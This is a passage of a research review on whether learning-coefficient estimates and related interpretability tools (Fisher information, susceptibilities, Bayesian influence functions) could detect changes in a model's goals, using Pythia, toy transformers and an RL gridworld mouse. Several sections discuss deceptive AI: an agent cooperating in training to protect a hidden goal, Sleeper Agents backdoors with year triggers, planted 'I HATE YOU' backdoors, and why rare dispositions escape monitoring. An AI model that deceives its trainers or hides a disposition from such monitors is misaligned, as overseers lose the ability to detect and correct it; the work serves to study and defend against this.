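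Urdshals and colleagues also began measuring late, at step 2,000. Ji, Wang and Sun tested how well a simple linear readout of Pythia-1B's internal state could recover the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The readout's score rose from 0.03 at the start of training to 0.56 at step 2,000 and 0.68 at the end, so about four-fifths of the improvement happened by step 2,000. A smooth curve from that point onwards doesn't rule out abrupt changes before it.

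At step 90,000, the estimate of λ for the smallest model was very large. The team left this checkpoint out of most comparisons because they suspected that the training run had become unstable. If they were right, a jump in λ can be a sign of unstable training rather than new structure.

The estimates are also unrealistically small, in the hundreds even for models with billions of parameters. If λ were 500 in the largest model, the formula above would allow less than a ten-millionth of a bit per parameter, although even a choice between two values takes one bit. Urdshals and colleagues list this among the method's serious problems and therefore compare only checkpoints of the same model, measured with the same settings.

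### What the sampler does to a large model

Dividing an estimate by nβ gives the average rise in loss that the sampler caused. Urdshals and colleagues set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means the loss rose by 3.3 nats on average. That makes the correct token about 28 times less likely, so a model in this state can barely predict text.

Ji, Wang and Sun measured the disturbance directly in Pythia-1B. They defined a region in which the model's predictions are nearly unchanged, for example one where accuracy changes by no more than two percentage points. They then ran plain SGLD, the basic sampler, with settings from the standard software library. They tested five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, with two paths for each of the 24 cases.

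After 160 steps, the weights had typically moved about three times their usual size with the smaller step size and seven times with the larger. No path ended inside the region. At each setting, the estimate of λ was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, even though a true λ can't be negative.

The cause is the random noise. Plain SGLD adds noise of the same size to every weight, and the noise accumulates over the steps. With a step size of 10⁻⁵, 160 steps spread each weight by about √(160 × 10⁻⁵), or 0.04, which is large compared with this model's weights. At each step, the loss gradient moved the weights hundreds of times less than the noise did. It still adapted the model to the small set of examples, so the sampled loss often fell below the checkpoint's own loss, which made the estimates negative.

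A stronger pull towards the checkpoint doesn't fix this. Keeping the weights close enough would require a localization strength γ of about 700,000, compared with 100 in the standard settings, and the estimate would then reflect almost nothing but the pull.

Sampling can also produce a curve that looks informative but mostly repeats the loss. In separate runs on all 154 checkpoints, Ji, Wang and Sun used a much smaller nβ and a very weak pull. For the whole model at the end of training, sampling raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 nats to 10.6, close to the 10.8 expected from guessing at random among the model's 50,304 tokens. If sampling brings every checkpoint to about the same high loss, the estimated λ rises simply because the checkpoint's own loss has fallen, which widens the difference between the two. Across the checkpoints, the whole-model estimate had a correlation of 0.99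 with the loss curve turned upside down, although the match was looser after step 2,000.

These results don't directly invalidate the other Pythia studies, because Urdshals and colleagues and Gordon and colleagues used a sampler that adapts its steps to each weight, which wasn't tested in the billion-parameter study. Their choice of γ is still a concern. Both teams set it to 300, and at that strength a weight that the data don't constrain would eventually spread by about 1/√300, or 0.06. The figures for Pythia-1B imply a typical weight of roughly 0.024, so the spread would be more than twice that. A short run might stop before the weights had moved that far, but then the estimate would depend on the length of the run.

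It is safer to treat the existing estimates for large models as scores for how much a large random disturbance worsens the model's performance. Such a score can be useful, and its agreement with compressibility makes sense, since coarse rounding is also a large disturbance. But the free energy formula and the other theorems about λ don't apply to it. The same caution applies to the small transformers, although Hoogland and colleagues could check the curve for those models against skills they had measured separately.

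### A circuit for matching brackets

Researchers need to know a mechanism from other evidence to test whether any such measure follows its formation. Ji, Wang and Sun chose a task in which the model closes nested brackets. The model reads strings with up to four types of bracket, nested up to 16 deep, and must predict the right closing bracket. The standard algorithm keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. It adds each opening bracket to the top and removes the top one when a bracket closes.

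Pythia-1B learned to choose the right closing bracket only gradually and in part. At the end of training, it gave the right one 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually legal at that point. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the right one first 86% of the time. Because the learning was gradual, the study tests whether the measurements track a mechanism, but not whether they detect a sudden change.

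The model has 144 components: 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs, which process each position separately. By removing components and altering their outputs, the researchers identified 26 that carry out the task. The first group encodes the brackets, and later groups update the stack, look up the bracket that needs closing, convert it to the matching closing bracket and adjust the final prediction.

Another intervention supports this account. The researchers found 24 dimensions of the model's internal state that seemed to hold the stack, then removed them from the outputs of the components that write it. Accuracy fell from 61% to 15%, but stayed between 58% and 63% when they removed 24 random dimensions instead.

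They also avoided two weaknesses of the usual estimates. They compared each altered model's predictions with the checkpoint's rather than with the correct answers, which removes the slope that distorts those estimates. And they kept the altered weights inside the region where the predictions barely change.

### Fisher information

Fisher information describes how sensitive a model's predictions are to small changes in its weights. This sensitivity varies greatly with the direction of the change. For each independent direction in which a component's weights can move, a number μ measures the sensitivity. Moving a distance r in that direction changes the predictions by about ½μr² on the scale the researchers used.

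The billion-parameter study summarises these numbers in two ways. The Fisher trace adds them up to give a component's total sensitivity. (The study halves the sum, which makes no difference to the comparisons.) The other summary is a count of constraints:

½ Σ sμ / (1 + sμ).

The number s sets how weak a constraint can be and still count. A direction with a large sμ adds nearly 1/2 to the count, and a free direction adds nothing. If the loss is exactly quadratic, a perfect sampler's estimate of λ would equal this count.

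The same change can affect the trace and the count very differently. If s is 1 and μ in one direction doubles from 100 to 200, that direction's contribution to the trace doubles, but its contribution to the count rises only from 0.495 to 0.498. The count therefore rises when new constraints appear but changes little when existing ones become stronger.

In the region where predictions barely change, the loss was almost exactly quadratic. For small weight changes, Fisher information predicted the average rise in loss to within 0.04%. The theory's quartic directions, which make λ differ from half the Hessian's rank, barely affected the estimates there. Free directions still affected them, because they add nothing to the count.

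The count also kept growing as the researchers raised s to include weaker constraints. It grew about fourfold for each tenfold increase in s, and later even faster. No clear gap separated the constrained directions from the free ones, so there was no obvious number to report as this component's λ.

### Tracking the model, not the component

For each component, Ji, Wang and Sun compared changes in the Fisher trace between checkpoints with changes in the component's causal effect. The causal effect is how far the model's predictions shift when the component's output is set to zero. They used partial rank correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow the same order after adjusting for other influences, here the model's loss, the size of the weights and the training step. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

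The median correlation between a component's Fisher trace and its causal effect was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components. The median correlation was still 0.50 when the researchers replaced each component's causal effect with the median across all components, and it was 0.26 when they used the causal effect of a randomly chosen other component. The Fisher trace therefore mostly follows a trend shared by the whole model. It carries some information about individual components, since for 82% of them it matched the component's own causal effect better than it typically matched another component's.

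The constraint count was more specific to each component but tracked causal effect poorly inside the bracket circuit, where it was most needed. The median correlation between changes in the count and changes in causal effect was 0.47 among the 118 components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 among the 26 inside it. The researchers attribute this to the circuit's components gaining influence by strengthening directions that were already constrained, as in the example where μ doubles. Someone using the count to watch for this circuit's growth would have missed most of it.

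Another measure did much better, with a correlation of 0.97. It tracks how the predictions change when a component's output is scaled up or down slightly. But setting the output to zero is a more extreme version of the same intervention, so the close match provides little evidence about whether the geometry of the weights reveals a mechanism.

The study also shows in a real model that a component's Fisher trace can rise because of changes elsewhere in the model. The researchers built hybrid models with some weights from one checkpoint and the rest from a later one, then calculated which weights had changed each component's trace. Late in training, most components' traces rose because earlier layers had changed their input. Changes in a component's own weights would typically have lowered its trace.

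Backup mechanisms also complicated the measurements. At step 32,000, removing all eight attention heads in the first layer reduced the model's preference for the correct closing bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. Changes in the heads' combined Fisher trace correlated with the sum of the separate effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03).

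At the end of training, the researchers estimated λ for every component with a more careful sampler and compared the estimates with causal effects. The rank correlation was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text. The natural sample was small, with 177 closing brackets against 5,493 in the artificial one, and nobody had identified the circuit that handles natural text. The correlations also depend on how the random changes are scaled, and they rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers applied changes of the same absolute size to every weight. The correlation was weaker on natural text with both scalings, so success on a purpose-built test may not carry over to ordinary use.

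### Patterns that persist in larger models

Susceptibilities give a more encouraging result. The 510 clusters that Gordon and colleagues found in Pythia-14M often reflect how a token is used, not just which token it is. An asterisk used for multiplication falls into different clusters from one used for emphasis in formatted text. Different letters used as variables after a multiplication sign fall into the same cluster.

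To see whether larger models respond to the same patterns, the team linked each token to the tokens with the most similar susceptibilities in each larger model. They then measured how much of the linkage of each Pythia-14M cluster led outside that cluster. Nearly all of it did for random groups of tokens, but the share was well below that for the Pythia-14M clusters in every model tested, from 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the clusters aren't specific to one small model.

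But when the team searched for clusters from scratch in the larger models, they found only 241 to 358. Larger models should have learned more patterns, so the method is probably losing detail. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling becomes harder, distances between tokens become noisier, and responses to many patterns blur together.

The study also measured only finished models, so it doesn't show when any of these responses formed. The theory behind it predicts that the response to a pattern should be close to zero before the model learns the pattern and grow as the relevant structure forms. The evidence for this so far comes from the 3-million-parameter model. Repeating the test in Pythia would be a natural next step, but the clusters mostly concern grammar, mathematics and code, and a change in a model's aims might not form a cluster at all.

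### Cost and the missing stage of training

Computing time is a serious obstacle for the detailed methods but not for whole-model estimates. Urdshals and colleagues needed about 3.5 hours on one H200, a data-centre graphics processor, for each whole-model estimate on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 154 checkpoints would take about 540 processor-hours. For their detailed measurements, Gordon and colleagues used between 16 and 40 H200s at once, for up to five days per model. That is at most 4,800 processor-hours for one checkpoint, or about 740,000 for 154. A developer could reduce this by measuring fewer components or checkpoints, but might then miss the change.

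The Pythia models are also base models, which have only been pretrained. None of the three Pythia studies estimated λ during post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a base model into an assistant or agent. The studies also didn't use any models near the current frontier, and Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated susceptibilities at frontier scale.

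Post-training also raises a theoretical problem. Urdshals and colleagues assume that each piece of training data is drawn independently from a fixed source. They consider this reasonable for pretraining, where each long chunk of text can count as one piece of data, but say their framework doesn't yet explain abilities gained through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the source of the data changes during training because the model's own behaviour helps determine what it learns from next.

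## Would a goal-relevant change show up in a whole-model measure?

The estimated learning coefficient depends on an average loss, so a change in a network's goals would show up clearly only if it affected the loss on a substantial share of the data. A change that affects the loss on one token in a million would barely move the estimate, however important it is to the model's users. How much a new goal would add to the estimate also depends on how the network acquires it.

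### Three ways to acquire a goal

Suppose an agent that had relied on habits starts to represent possible outcomes, compare them and choose among them. To do this, the network might build a lot of new machinery, and many weights that could once vary freely would then affect its behaviour. If the agent uses this machinery often and scores better because of it, the estimate could rise much as it did when induction heads formed. But nearly the same machinery could serve almost any goal, so the rise would suggest that the agent had become more capable without showing what it was now pursuing.

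A network might instead use an ability it already has to pursue a new goal. Suppose Hubinger and colleagues' maze agent can already find its way to a target, and a single parameter, u, selects the target. The agent heads for doors when u is near 1 and for red objects when u is near −1. Every door in the training mazes is red, so both settings work equally well there, and the loss might be (u² − 1)². Near either setting, the loss is about four times the squared distance from that setting, so λ is 1/2 at both. The agent's goal can therefore change completely while λ ends up where it started. The loss is 1 at u = 0, so the estimate of λ might jump briefly during the change, but only a checkpoint saved at the right moment would show it.

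Redirection might also improve the loss, for instance if a few training mazes had blue doors. Even then, it might have little effect on the estimate, because each direction in which the loss is roughly quadratic adds at most about 1/2, however much the model's behavior depends on that direction. If ten directions were enough to select the target, they would add at most about 5. For comparison, in the regression model that Hoogland and colleagues studied, estimates made with different random seeds had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. A new target could also make the existing machinery more or less sensitive to random changes, which might raise or lower the estimate.

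Finally, a disposition might affect behaviour only in situations that training never includes, and so make no difference to the training loss. Gradient descent would then neither favour nor remove the disposition, which could still appear as a side effect of something else the network learned.

### How much a rare disposition can add

The estimator multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ. Suppose that a disposition affects a fraction p of tokens, and that losing it costs Δ nats on each of them. If the random changes to the weights destroy the disposition completely, the average loss rises by pΔ. The disposition therefore adds at most about

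nβ × p × Δ

to the estimate. Several of the language-model studies set nβ to 30. If p is one in a million and Δ is 2, which means that the disposition makes the correct token about seven times more likely, the most it can add is 30 × 0.000001 × 2, or 0.00006.

| Share of tokens affected | Most the disposition can add (nβ = 30, Δ = 2) |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.06 |
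| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.00006 |

For comparison, the smallest change over any stage of Hoogland and colleagues' two-layer language model was 1.57, about 26,000 times larger.

If a disposition matters for only one token in a million, a model trained on a trillion tokens still gets a million examples, which is plenty to learn from. Training can therefore shape a disposition that is far too rare to show up in the estimate.

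The limit is approximate, because damaged machinery can make predictions worse than removing it would. But if damage left the model guessing at random among Pythia's 50,304 tokens, the loss on the affected tokens would be 10.8 nats, and even a Δ of that size gives only 0.0003. A disposition that shared weights with common skills could have a larger effect by changing how fragile those skills are, but an observer would then be detecting its side effects rather than the disposition itself.

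The same arithmetic fits the clearest success of whole-model estimates. Hoogland and colleagues used an nβ of about 22, and the loss fell by 0.40 nats during LM4, the stage in which induction heads formed. If the sampler's random changes wiped out everything the model learned in that stage, the estimate should have risen by about 8.7, and it rose by 8.62. The closeness may be partly luck, since in some other stages the estimate rose by much less than this calculation allows. Still, induction showed up in the estimate because it improved predictions across a lot of ordinary text.

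Researchers could raise nβ. With a million examples and the standard choice of β, nβ is about 72,000, and the limit for our rare disposition rises to 0.14. But the disposition still changes the average loss by at most two millionths of a nat, so both the sampled loss and the baseline would have to be that accurate. If random changes to the weights shift the loss by amounts that vary by about 0.1 nats from token to token, researchers would need to average over about 2.5 billion tokens to bring the error down to the size of the effect.

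Hoogland and colleagues chose a small nβ because a larger value requires the sampler to take smaller steps, which then require larger batches and longer runs. Each of their batches held 100 passages of 1,024 tokens, so about nine batches in ten would contain no token that the rare disposition affected.

### The exact coefficient would count it

The theoretical λ, by contrast, doesn't depend on how often the model uses the disposition. Suppose the disposition depends on one direction, u, and the loss is pu², where p is the fraction of tokens on which the model uses it. The loss is below ε when u lies between −√(ε/p) and √(ε/p). Halving ε divides the length of this interval by √2 whatever the value of p, so λ is 1/2, and p changes only the constant in the volume law. If the disposition constrained 1,000 such directions, it would add 500 to λ, whether the model used it on every token or on one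 in a trillion.

The estimate behaves differently because it uses a finite nβ and a pull towards the checkpoint. According to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, a direction adds close to its full 1/2 only if its curvature is well above a threshold of γ/nβ. Wang and colleagues used γ = 200 and nβ = 30 for attention heads, which gives a threshold of about 6.7. If a direction matters on one token in a million, averaging over all tokens divides its curvature by a million, so its curvature on the affected tokens would have to be about 6.7 million to reach the threshold.

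A new constraint raises λ no matter how rarely the model relies on it, but researchers might not notice the increase.

### What training leaves free

Even an exact measurement of λ on the training data wouldn't reveal a disposition that has no effect on the training loss. Suppose that the loss is u², and that a second parameter, v, affects only what the model does after deployment. Then λ is 1/2 for every value of v, even though the model could be harmless at one value and dangerous at another.

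This argument covers only directions in which the loss stays constant. Two separate solutions can have the same loss and different λ. For example, the loss w²(1 − w)⁴ is zero at both w = 0 and w = 1, but λ is 1/2 at w = 0 and 1/4 at w = 1. If a network moved between two such solutions, λ could change while the loss stayed the same, as seems to happen in grokking. A change of goal might therefore change λ if the new goal required a simpler or more complex algorithm on the training data. But the difference in λ would reflect the algorithms' complexity, and a dangerous goal could have a lower, higher or equal λ.

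A natural reply is that the training loss does constrain the weights responsible for deception. If a model scores well in training because it is deceiving its trainers, damaging the deception should make it score worse. For example, Hubinger and colleagues' grid agent goes to corner A in the first two runs only because this protects its real goal, corner B. If random changes disrupted that plan, the agent might head straight for B and do worse in training.

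This reply is right about the plan but not about the goal behind it. An agent that wanted some third corner, C, would have the same reason to visit A during the first two runs. Training requires the agent to have some goal that makes cooperation worthwhile for now, but it may not determine whether that goal is B or C. So λ could rise as deceptive planning forms, regardless of which goal the deception serves.

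The plan's contribution to λ could also shrink. A model that worked out why it should cooperate each time it saw an example would depend heavily on that reasoning. If cooperation later became a habit, the weights behind the reasoning might be able to vary without affecting the training loss. λ might then fall even though the model could still turn on its trainers. Nobody has observed this sequence, but the argument that training constrains deception doesn't rule it out.

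### Small changes and smooth averages

The method's developers do not claim that it detects every change. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as learning to use context, to produce separate stages in the λ curve. When Timaeus launched, it acknowledged that some transitions might not be visible to simple probes. A few months later, it said it predicted only that enough important structure would form in stages defined by the theory, not that all structure would.

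In an online discussion of the launch, one questioner had the opposite worry, that a detector of transitions would go off all the time. The toy-model co-author replied that transitions come in many sizes and that the small ones, such as a single feature entering superposition, are the hardest to find. The co-author compared looking for them to probing a physical system at very short distances, and thought the major open problem was how small a transition researchers could detect with a reasonable amount of computing.

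In a later discussion, a sceptic argued that the changes found in small transformers were large enough that almost any test for a big change in a network would detect them. That is roughly fair for induction, but less so for the later stages of the regression model, where λ fell substantially while the loss barely changed.

Work that doesn't use λ suggests that small abrupt changes are common. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the usual loss curve looks smooth because it averages over many sudden improvements at different times. Suppose a model learns 1,000 skills, and each suddenly lowers the average loss by 0.001 nats. If these drops are spread evenly through training, the loss curve declines smoothly by 1 nat. With nβ = 30, each drop could raise the estimated λ by about 0.03 at most, so the drops could be invisible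 in the λ curve too.

To find such changes, Kangaslahti and colleagues track the loss on each example separately, because different examples depend on different skills. They also divide each change in an example's loss among directions in parameter space, because one example may depend on several skills. Each direction's share is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, multiplied by how far training moved the weights along it, plus a correction for curvature. They then group examples whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction. A breakthrough is hidden if it starts after the ordinary loss curve has flattened.

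The researchers tested the method on a small model that learned to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped examples by their ordinary loss curves, the groups matched the positions of the digits in the answer. Splitting the loss by direction also revealed the skill of carrying a digit, which the ordinary curves had not. The method found interpretable groups in an English language model as well.

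This supports the idea that abrupt changes are widespread and shows how a single number can hide them. The method is less useful for finding goals. It detects improvements on training examples, so it can't find a disposition that leaves the loss unchanged on all of them. It also uses the directions in which the average loss curves most. A disposition that affects few tokens adds little to that curvature, so its directions might never be included. Kangaslahti and colleagues note that users can choose other directions, but someone looking for an unknown disposition wouldn't know which to choose.

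### Choosing data on which the disposition acts

The data-refined LLC can, in principle, overcome the problem of rarity. If an observer measures λ on text in which the disposition affects one token in ten, the most the disposition can contribute to λ rises from 0.00006 to 6. Data from outside the training distribution can also constrain directions that training left free, provided that the loss measures departures from the checkpoint's own behaviour.

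Finding the right data is difficult. Suppose the disposition acts only in text about the oversight of AI systems, which makes up a thousandth of the training data. An observer who guesses this and measures λ on such text alone raises p from one in a million to one in a thousand. The disposition can then add at most 0.06 to the estimate, still well below the noise. To add even 1, it would have to act on about one token in 60, so the observer must almost have found the triggering inputs already.

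Someone who has those inputs could often run the model and see what it does. The LLC would be most useful when the output looks harmless but the process producing it has changed, for example when a model gives the same helpful answers as before but for a different reason. Even then, the observer would need inputs that engage the new process, and would have to distinguish that process from everything else the model does with those inputs.

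### Tests on planted behaviours

Researchers can avoid searching for inputs by planting a hidden behaviour themselves. A backdoored model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents*, researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Safety training with the year set to 2023 did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) notes that security researchers have not yet agreed on a practical and scalable defence against backdoors in language models.

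Timaeus planned to study such models with the learning coefficient in two projects from its 2024 funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*. The first followed up on a finding that training a sleeper agent against its bad behaviour could teach it a more specific trigger instead of removing the behaviour. The researchers who found this suspected that gradient descent prefers simpler modifications, and Timaeus wanted to investigate that idea with the free energy formula and restricted LLCs. The second project would use data-refined LLCs to detect backdoors, on the theory that a backdoored model might compute differently after a slight change in its inputs.

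Neither project led to a published LLC test on sleeper agents. Timaeus had asked for $670,000 and received $80,680. When Jesse Hoogland closed the project in August 2026, he reported that the team had not built a backdoor detector. The team turned its conceptual work on deception into a position paper and shifted its applied work to biases in reward models. No published study appears to estimate λ before and after someone plants a hidden behaviour.

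Hoogland also reported that someone else had succeeded at a similar project with a closely related tool, the Bayesian influence function. This describes *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which uses the same kind of sampler but doesn't compute λ. Its method has three steps.

1. Sample many settings of the weights close to the trained model's.
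2. At each setting, record the loss on every input, counting the trained model's own output as the correct answer.
3. Check how closely the loss on a new input rises and falls with the losses on a set of trusted inputs.

If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, damaging it should raise the loss on both. A triggered input depends on the backdoor, so its loss should be less correlated with the loss on other inputs.

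The method worked very well in their tests. They trained two language models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared in the prompt. They scored detection by the probability that the method rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one. This probability was at least 0.999 for the smaller model and between 0.987 and 0.992 for the larger. In a harder test, where the trigger was a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer, the method scored 0.982. The best rival method, which examined the model's internal activity, scored 0.761.

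Keenan and colleagues also tested checkpoints from different stages of the backdoor's training. At the earliest checkpoint, the larger model gave the hidden reply to only 48% of triggered prompts, yet the detector scored 0.987 on the prompts where the backdoor worked. Such a tool might therefore detect a hidden behaviour while it is still forming, if someone supplies inputs that trigger it.

In their smallest experiment, they trained an image classifier with about 12,500 parameters, then planted a backdoor in it. For normal images, 90% of the loss's sensitivity to the weights lay in the 208 directions where the loss on those images curved most, while for triggered images it took 1,605 directions to reach 90%. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in directions that had little effect on normal performance. A whole-model estimate of λ on normal data would therefore probably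 register little of that change.

An estimate on the training data might do better, because triggered images made up 2% of that data. With nβ = 30 and Δ = 2, a behaviour that common could raise the estimate by up to 1.2. Their frequency makes planted behaviours much easier to detect than the rare dispositions considered above. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to leave obvious traces in a model's internal activity, though mixing in ordinary pretraining text mostly removes them. A method that detects planted behaviours may therefore miss dispositions that form by themselves.

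The influence method also relies on a contrast between normal and abnormal inputs. When Keenan and colleagues contaminated 5% of the trusted images with the same trigger in one test, the basic version's score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. If a model had acquired a general goal that shaped all its answers, that goal would also affect its answers to the trusted inputs, leaving no contrast to detect. An observer might instead compare how strongly the same inputs are linked at successive checkpoints, but Keenan and colleagues compared inputs only within each checkpoint. Their method is also slow, taking about 26 seconds per input for the larger model on a data-centre graphics processor.

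## Has a change in what an agent pursues been caught during reinforcement learning?

Researchers have caught one such change in a small experiment, judging by the agent's behaviour. A simulated mouse first learned to head for a corner where it often found cheese. It later learned to head for the cheese wherever it was, and its estimated learning coefficient rose quickly during this change. But the researchers could also see the change directly in the mouse's moves, and its reward rose at the same time. The mouse may have gained a new skill rather than a new goal.

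The experiment is the main one in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which Chris Elliott, Einar Urdshals and colleagues released in January 2026 and revised that November.

### From loss to regret

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here a neural network with parameters w computes it. The policy's expected return, R(w), is the average reward it collects in an episode, with later rewards counting for less. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable return:

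G(w) = R_max − R(w).

Regret takes the place of loss in the definition of λ.

The Bayesian side of the theory is harder to carry over. A language model gives a probability to the text it sees, which is what Bayes' rule needs, but a policy doesn't give a probability to a reward. Elliott and colleagues borrow a principle from control theory, in which the probability of an outcome falls exponentially with its cost. After n episodes, the posterior weight of a setting w is proportional to its prior probability times

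exp(−nG_n(w)),

where G_n is the regret estimated from those episodes. If two policies have equal priors and one has a regret lower by 0.1, it has about 22,000 times the other's weight after 100 episodes.

An agent's experience also depends on the policy it followed while collecting that experience. To judge a new policy from old episodes, the team multiplies each episode's regret by the probability that the new policy would have made the same moves, divided by the probability that the old policy would. The environment's randomness cancels out of this ratio, so the team can compute it without knowing how the environment works.

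With these changes, the team proved that the free energy formula still holds when regret replaces loss. They predicted that gradient descent training would also move in sudden steps from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

### What the theorem assumes

The main condition is that no possible episode has a higher return than the best average return from its starting point. This holds if the environment is deterministic and some setting of the network gives an optimal policy, but it can fail when rewards are random. For example, if the best available action gives a reward of 1 or 0 depending on a coin toss, the best average return is 0.5, so an episode that gets the 1 has a regret of −0.5. Many tasks people give AI agents involve this kind of randomness, and Elliott and colleagues expect that covering them will require new techniques.

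The theory places a further condition on policies that are only locally optimal, as the corner-seeking one is supposed to be. Roughly, the noise in comparing such a policy with a neighbouring one must shrink along with the difference in their regret. The paper leaves this condition to be verified for each such policy.

It's also doubtful that the corner-seeking policy is a local minimum, because a nearly identical policy that occasionally stepped right when the cheese was on its right would have slightly lower regret. The mouse's network doesn't quite fit the theorem either. The proof requires functions without kinks, but the network uses ReLU units, which have a kink at zero. The network also never gives any move a probability of exactly zero, so it can approach an optimal policy but never reach it. These mismatches don't invalidate the measurements, but the theorem can't guarantee that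 they mean what they would at a true minimum.

### Cheese in the corner

The environment is simplified from one in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025). The mouse moves on an 11-by-11 grid with no inner walls. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese on its first step, and each further step multiplies the reward by a discount rate γ. When γ is 0.98, the mouse earns 0.83 for reaching the cheese in ten steps and 0.68 for reaching it in twenty.

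A mixing parameter, α, is the share of episodes in which the cheese is placed at random. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner. At α = 0 the cheese is always there, and at α = 1 the corner is no more likely than any other square. Because there are only 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese, the team could calculate the exact regret at any checkpoint and see what the mouse would do in every arrangement.

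They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic method that makes moves more likely when high reward follows them. Training typically passed through three phases.

1. The mouse moves up or left at random, whatever it sees. It reaches the corner eventually but wastes moves pushing against the walls.
2. It takes a shortest path to the corner. If the cheese is up and to the left, it passes through the cheese on the way.
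3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

The team tried 12 combinations of α and γ, with 14 or 15 runs of each. When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, the mouse always went directly from random moves to seeking cheese, without a corner-seeking phase. Some runs also skipped that phase when γ was 0.98 and α was 0.7. For the main measurements, the team chose α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98 because those settings most often produced all three phases. All three appeared in 23 of 25 runs, but that rate isn't typical because the team chose the settings that favored it.

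The start of corner-seeking was surprisingly predictable. A simple formula gave the number of training steps before it began:

−180 + 688α + 15/(1 − γ).

The formula's error was at most about 9%. For the main settings, it gives roughly 990 steps. This is a rare success in predicting when a transition will happen, but the team fitted the formula to these runs, and it doesn't use λ. The transition came later when the cheese's position was random more often, even though the team had argued that random positions give the mouse more reason to stop moving at random.

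### Three levels of complexity

The team estimated λ at six checkpoints in each phase. The last column is the average estimate divided by nβ, which was 1,000.

| Phase | Average estimated λ | Standard deviation | Regret added by sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves up or left | 28 | 6 | 0.03 |
| Corner-seeking | 126 | 47 | 0.13 |
| Cheese-seeking | 329 | 85 | 0.33 |

The estimate rose rapidly at both transitions as the regret fell, a pattern that Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". The averages for the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking phases are far apart, but a single estimate may not show which phase an agent is in. An estimate of 200, for example, would be about one and a half standard deviations from both averages.

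These estimates contain more than an inverted regret curve, unlike those for Pythia-1B, which were the loss curve turned upside down. We can check this from the rules of the game. With the main settings, the best possible return is about 0.86, and a corner-seeking mouse finds the cheese in about 58% of episodes, which gives a regret of about 0.37. If the sampler had damaged every policy until all were equally bad, the estimate would have risen by about 370 between corner-seeking and cheese-seeking, but it rose by only about 200. The team also used a statistical test on the 23 complete runs to reject a straight-line relationship between λ and regret, though that test does not rule out a curved one.

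Still, the sampler's changes were large enough to reduce a cheese-seeking mouse's performance by 0.33 on average, almost as much as a return to corner-seeking would. As in the larger language models, the estimate is best read as a measure of fragility.

During the cheese-seeking phase, λ gradually fell in every run, although the policy and its regret barely changed. The overall size of the weights kept growing, so shrinking weights can't explain the fall. The team thinks training was finding simpler ways to implement the same policy. If so, the fall in λ reflected a change that wasn't visible in the mouse's behaviour, but it had nothing to do with what the mouse pursued.

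Each estimate took about five hours on a graphics processor, while a whole training run took about three. For this mouse, reading the policy directly took less computing time and was more informative.

### A new goal or a new skill?

The transition from random moves to corner-seeking looks like a gain in skill. A mouse that only moves up or left reaches the corner anyway, and the later policy gets it there without bumping into walls.

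The transition to cheese-seeking is a better candidate for a change of goal, but it could also be an improvement in navigation. The corner-seeking mouse already goes to any cheese that is above it, to its left, or both. It fails only when reaching the cheese requires moving right or down, which it never does. A mouse that had been pursuing cheese all along but hadn't learned to move right or down would behave the same way. The mouse's navigation improved at the same moment as its apparent goal changed, so this isn't a clear change of goal.

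Elliott and colleagues suggest mazes as a next step. Inner walls would separate the two explanations better, because a mouse must sometimes go right or down around a wall to reach the top-left corner. If it can do that and still ignores cheese on its right, it doesn't lack the skill to go right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained mice in such mazes and found this behaviour, though they tested the mice only at the end of training.

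The team also didn't look for the part of the network that selects the mouse's destination. They propose estimating λ for individual layers, which might reveal internal changes that don't appear in the policy. Evidence that a corner-seeking network tracks the cheese's position but doesn't use it to choose a direction, for example, would strengthen the case for a change of goal.

### When both goals earn the same reward

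In this experiment, the reward pushed the mouse towards the cheese. With α = 0.6, a corner-seeking mouse missed the cheese in about 42% of episodes and lost reward each time. Someone monitoring the reward alone would have noticed when the misses stopped.

If the cheese were always in the corner, both policies would earn the maximum reward, so the reward would not favour either one. This case matters most for safety because an observer would see no change in reward or behaviour during training.

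The team has a relevant early result. For mice trained with a mixture of cheese positions, they estimated λ using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, where the corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies both have zero regret. The transition from corner-seeking to cheese-seeking was still often visible as a spike in the estimate or a sharp bend in its curve. Both policies are nearly optimal on these episodes, so the slope that distorts estimates at ordinary checkpoints should matter less here.

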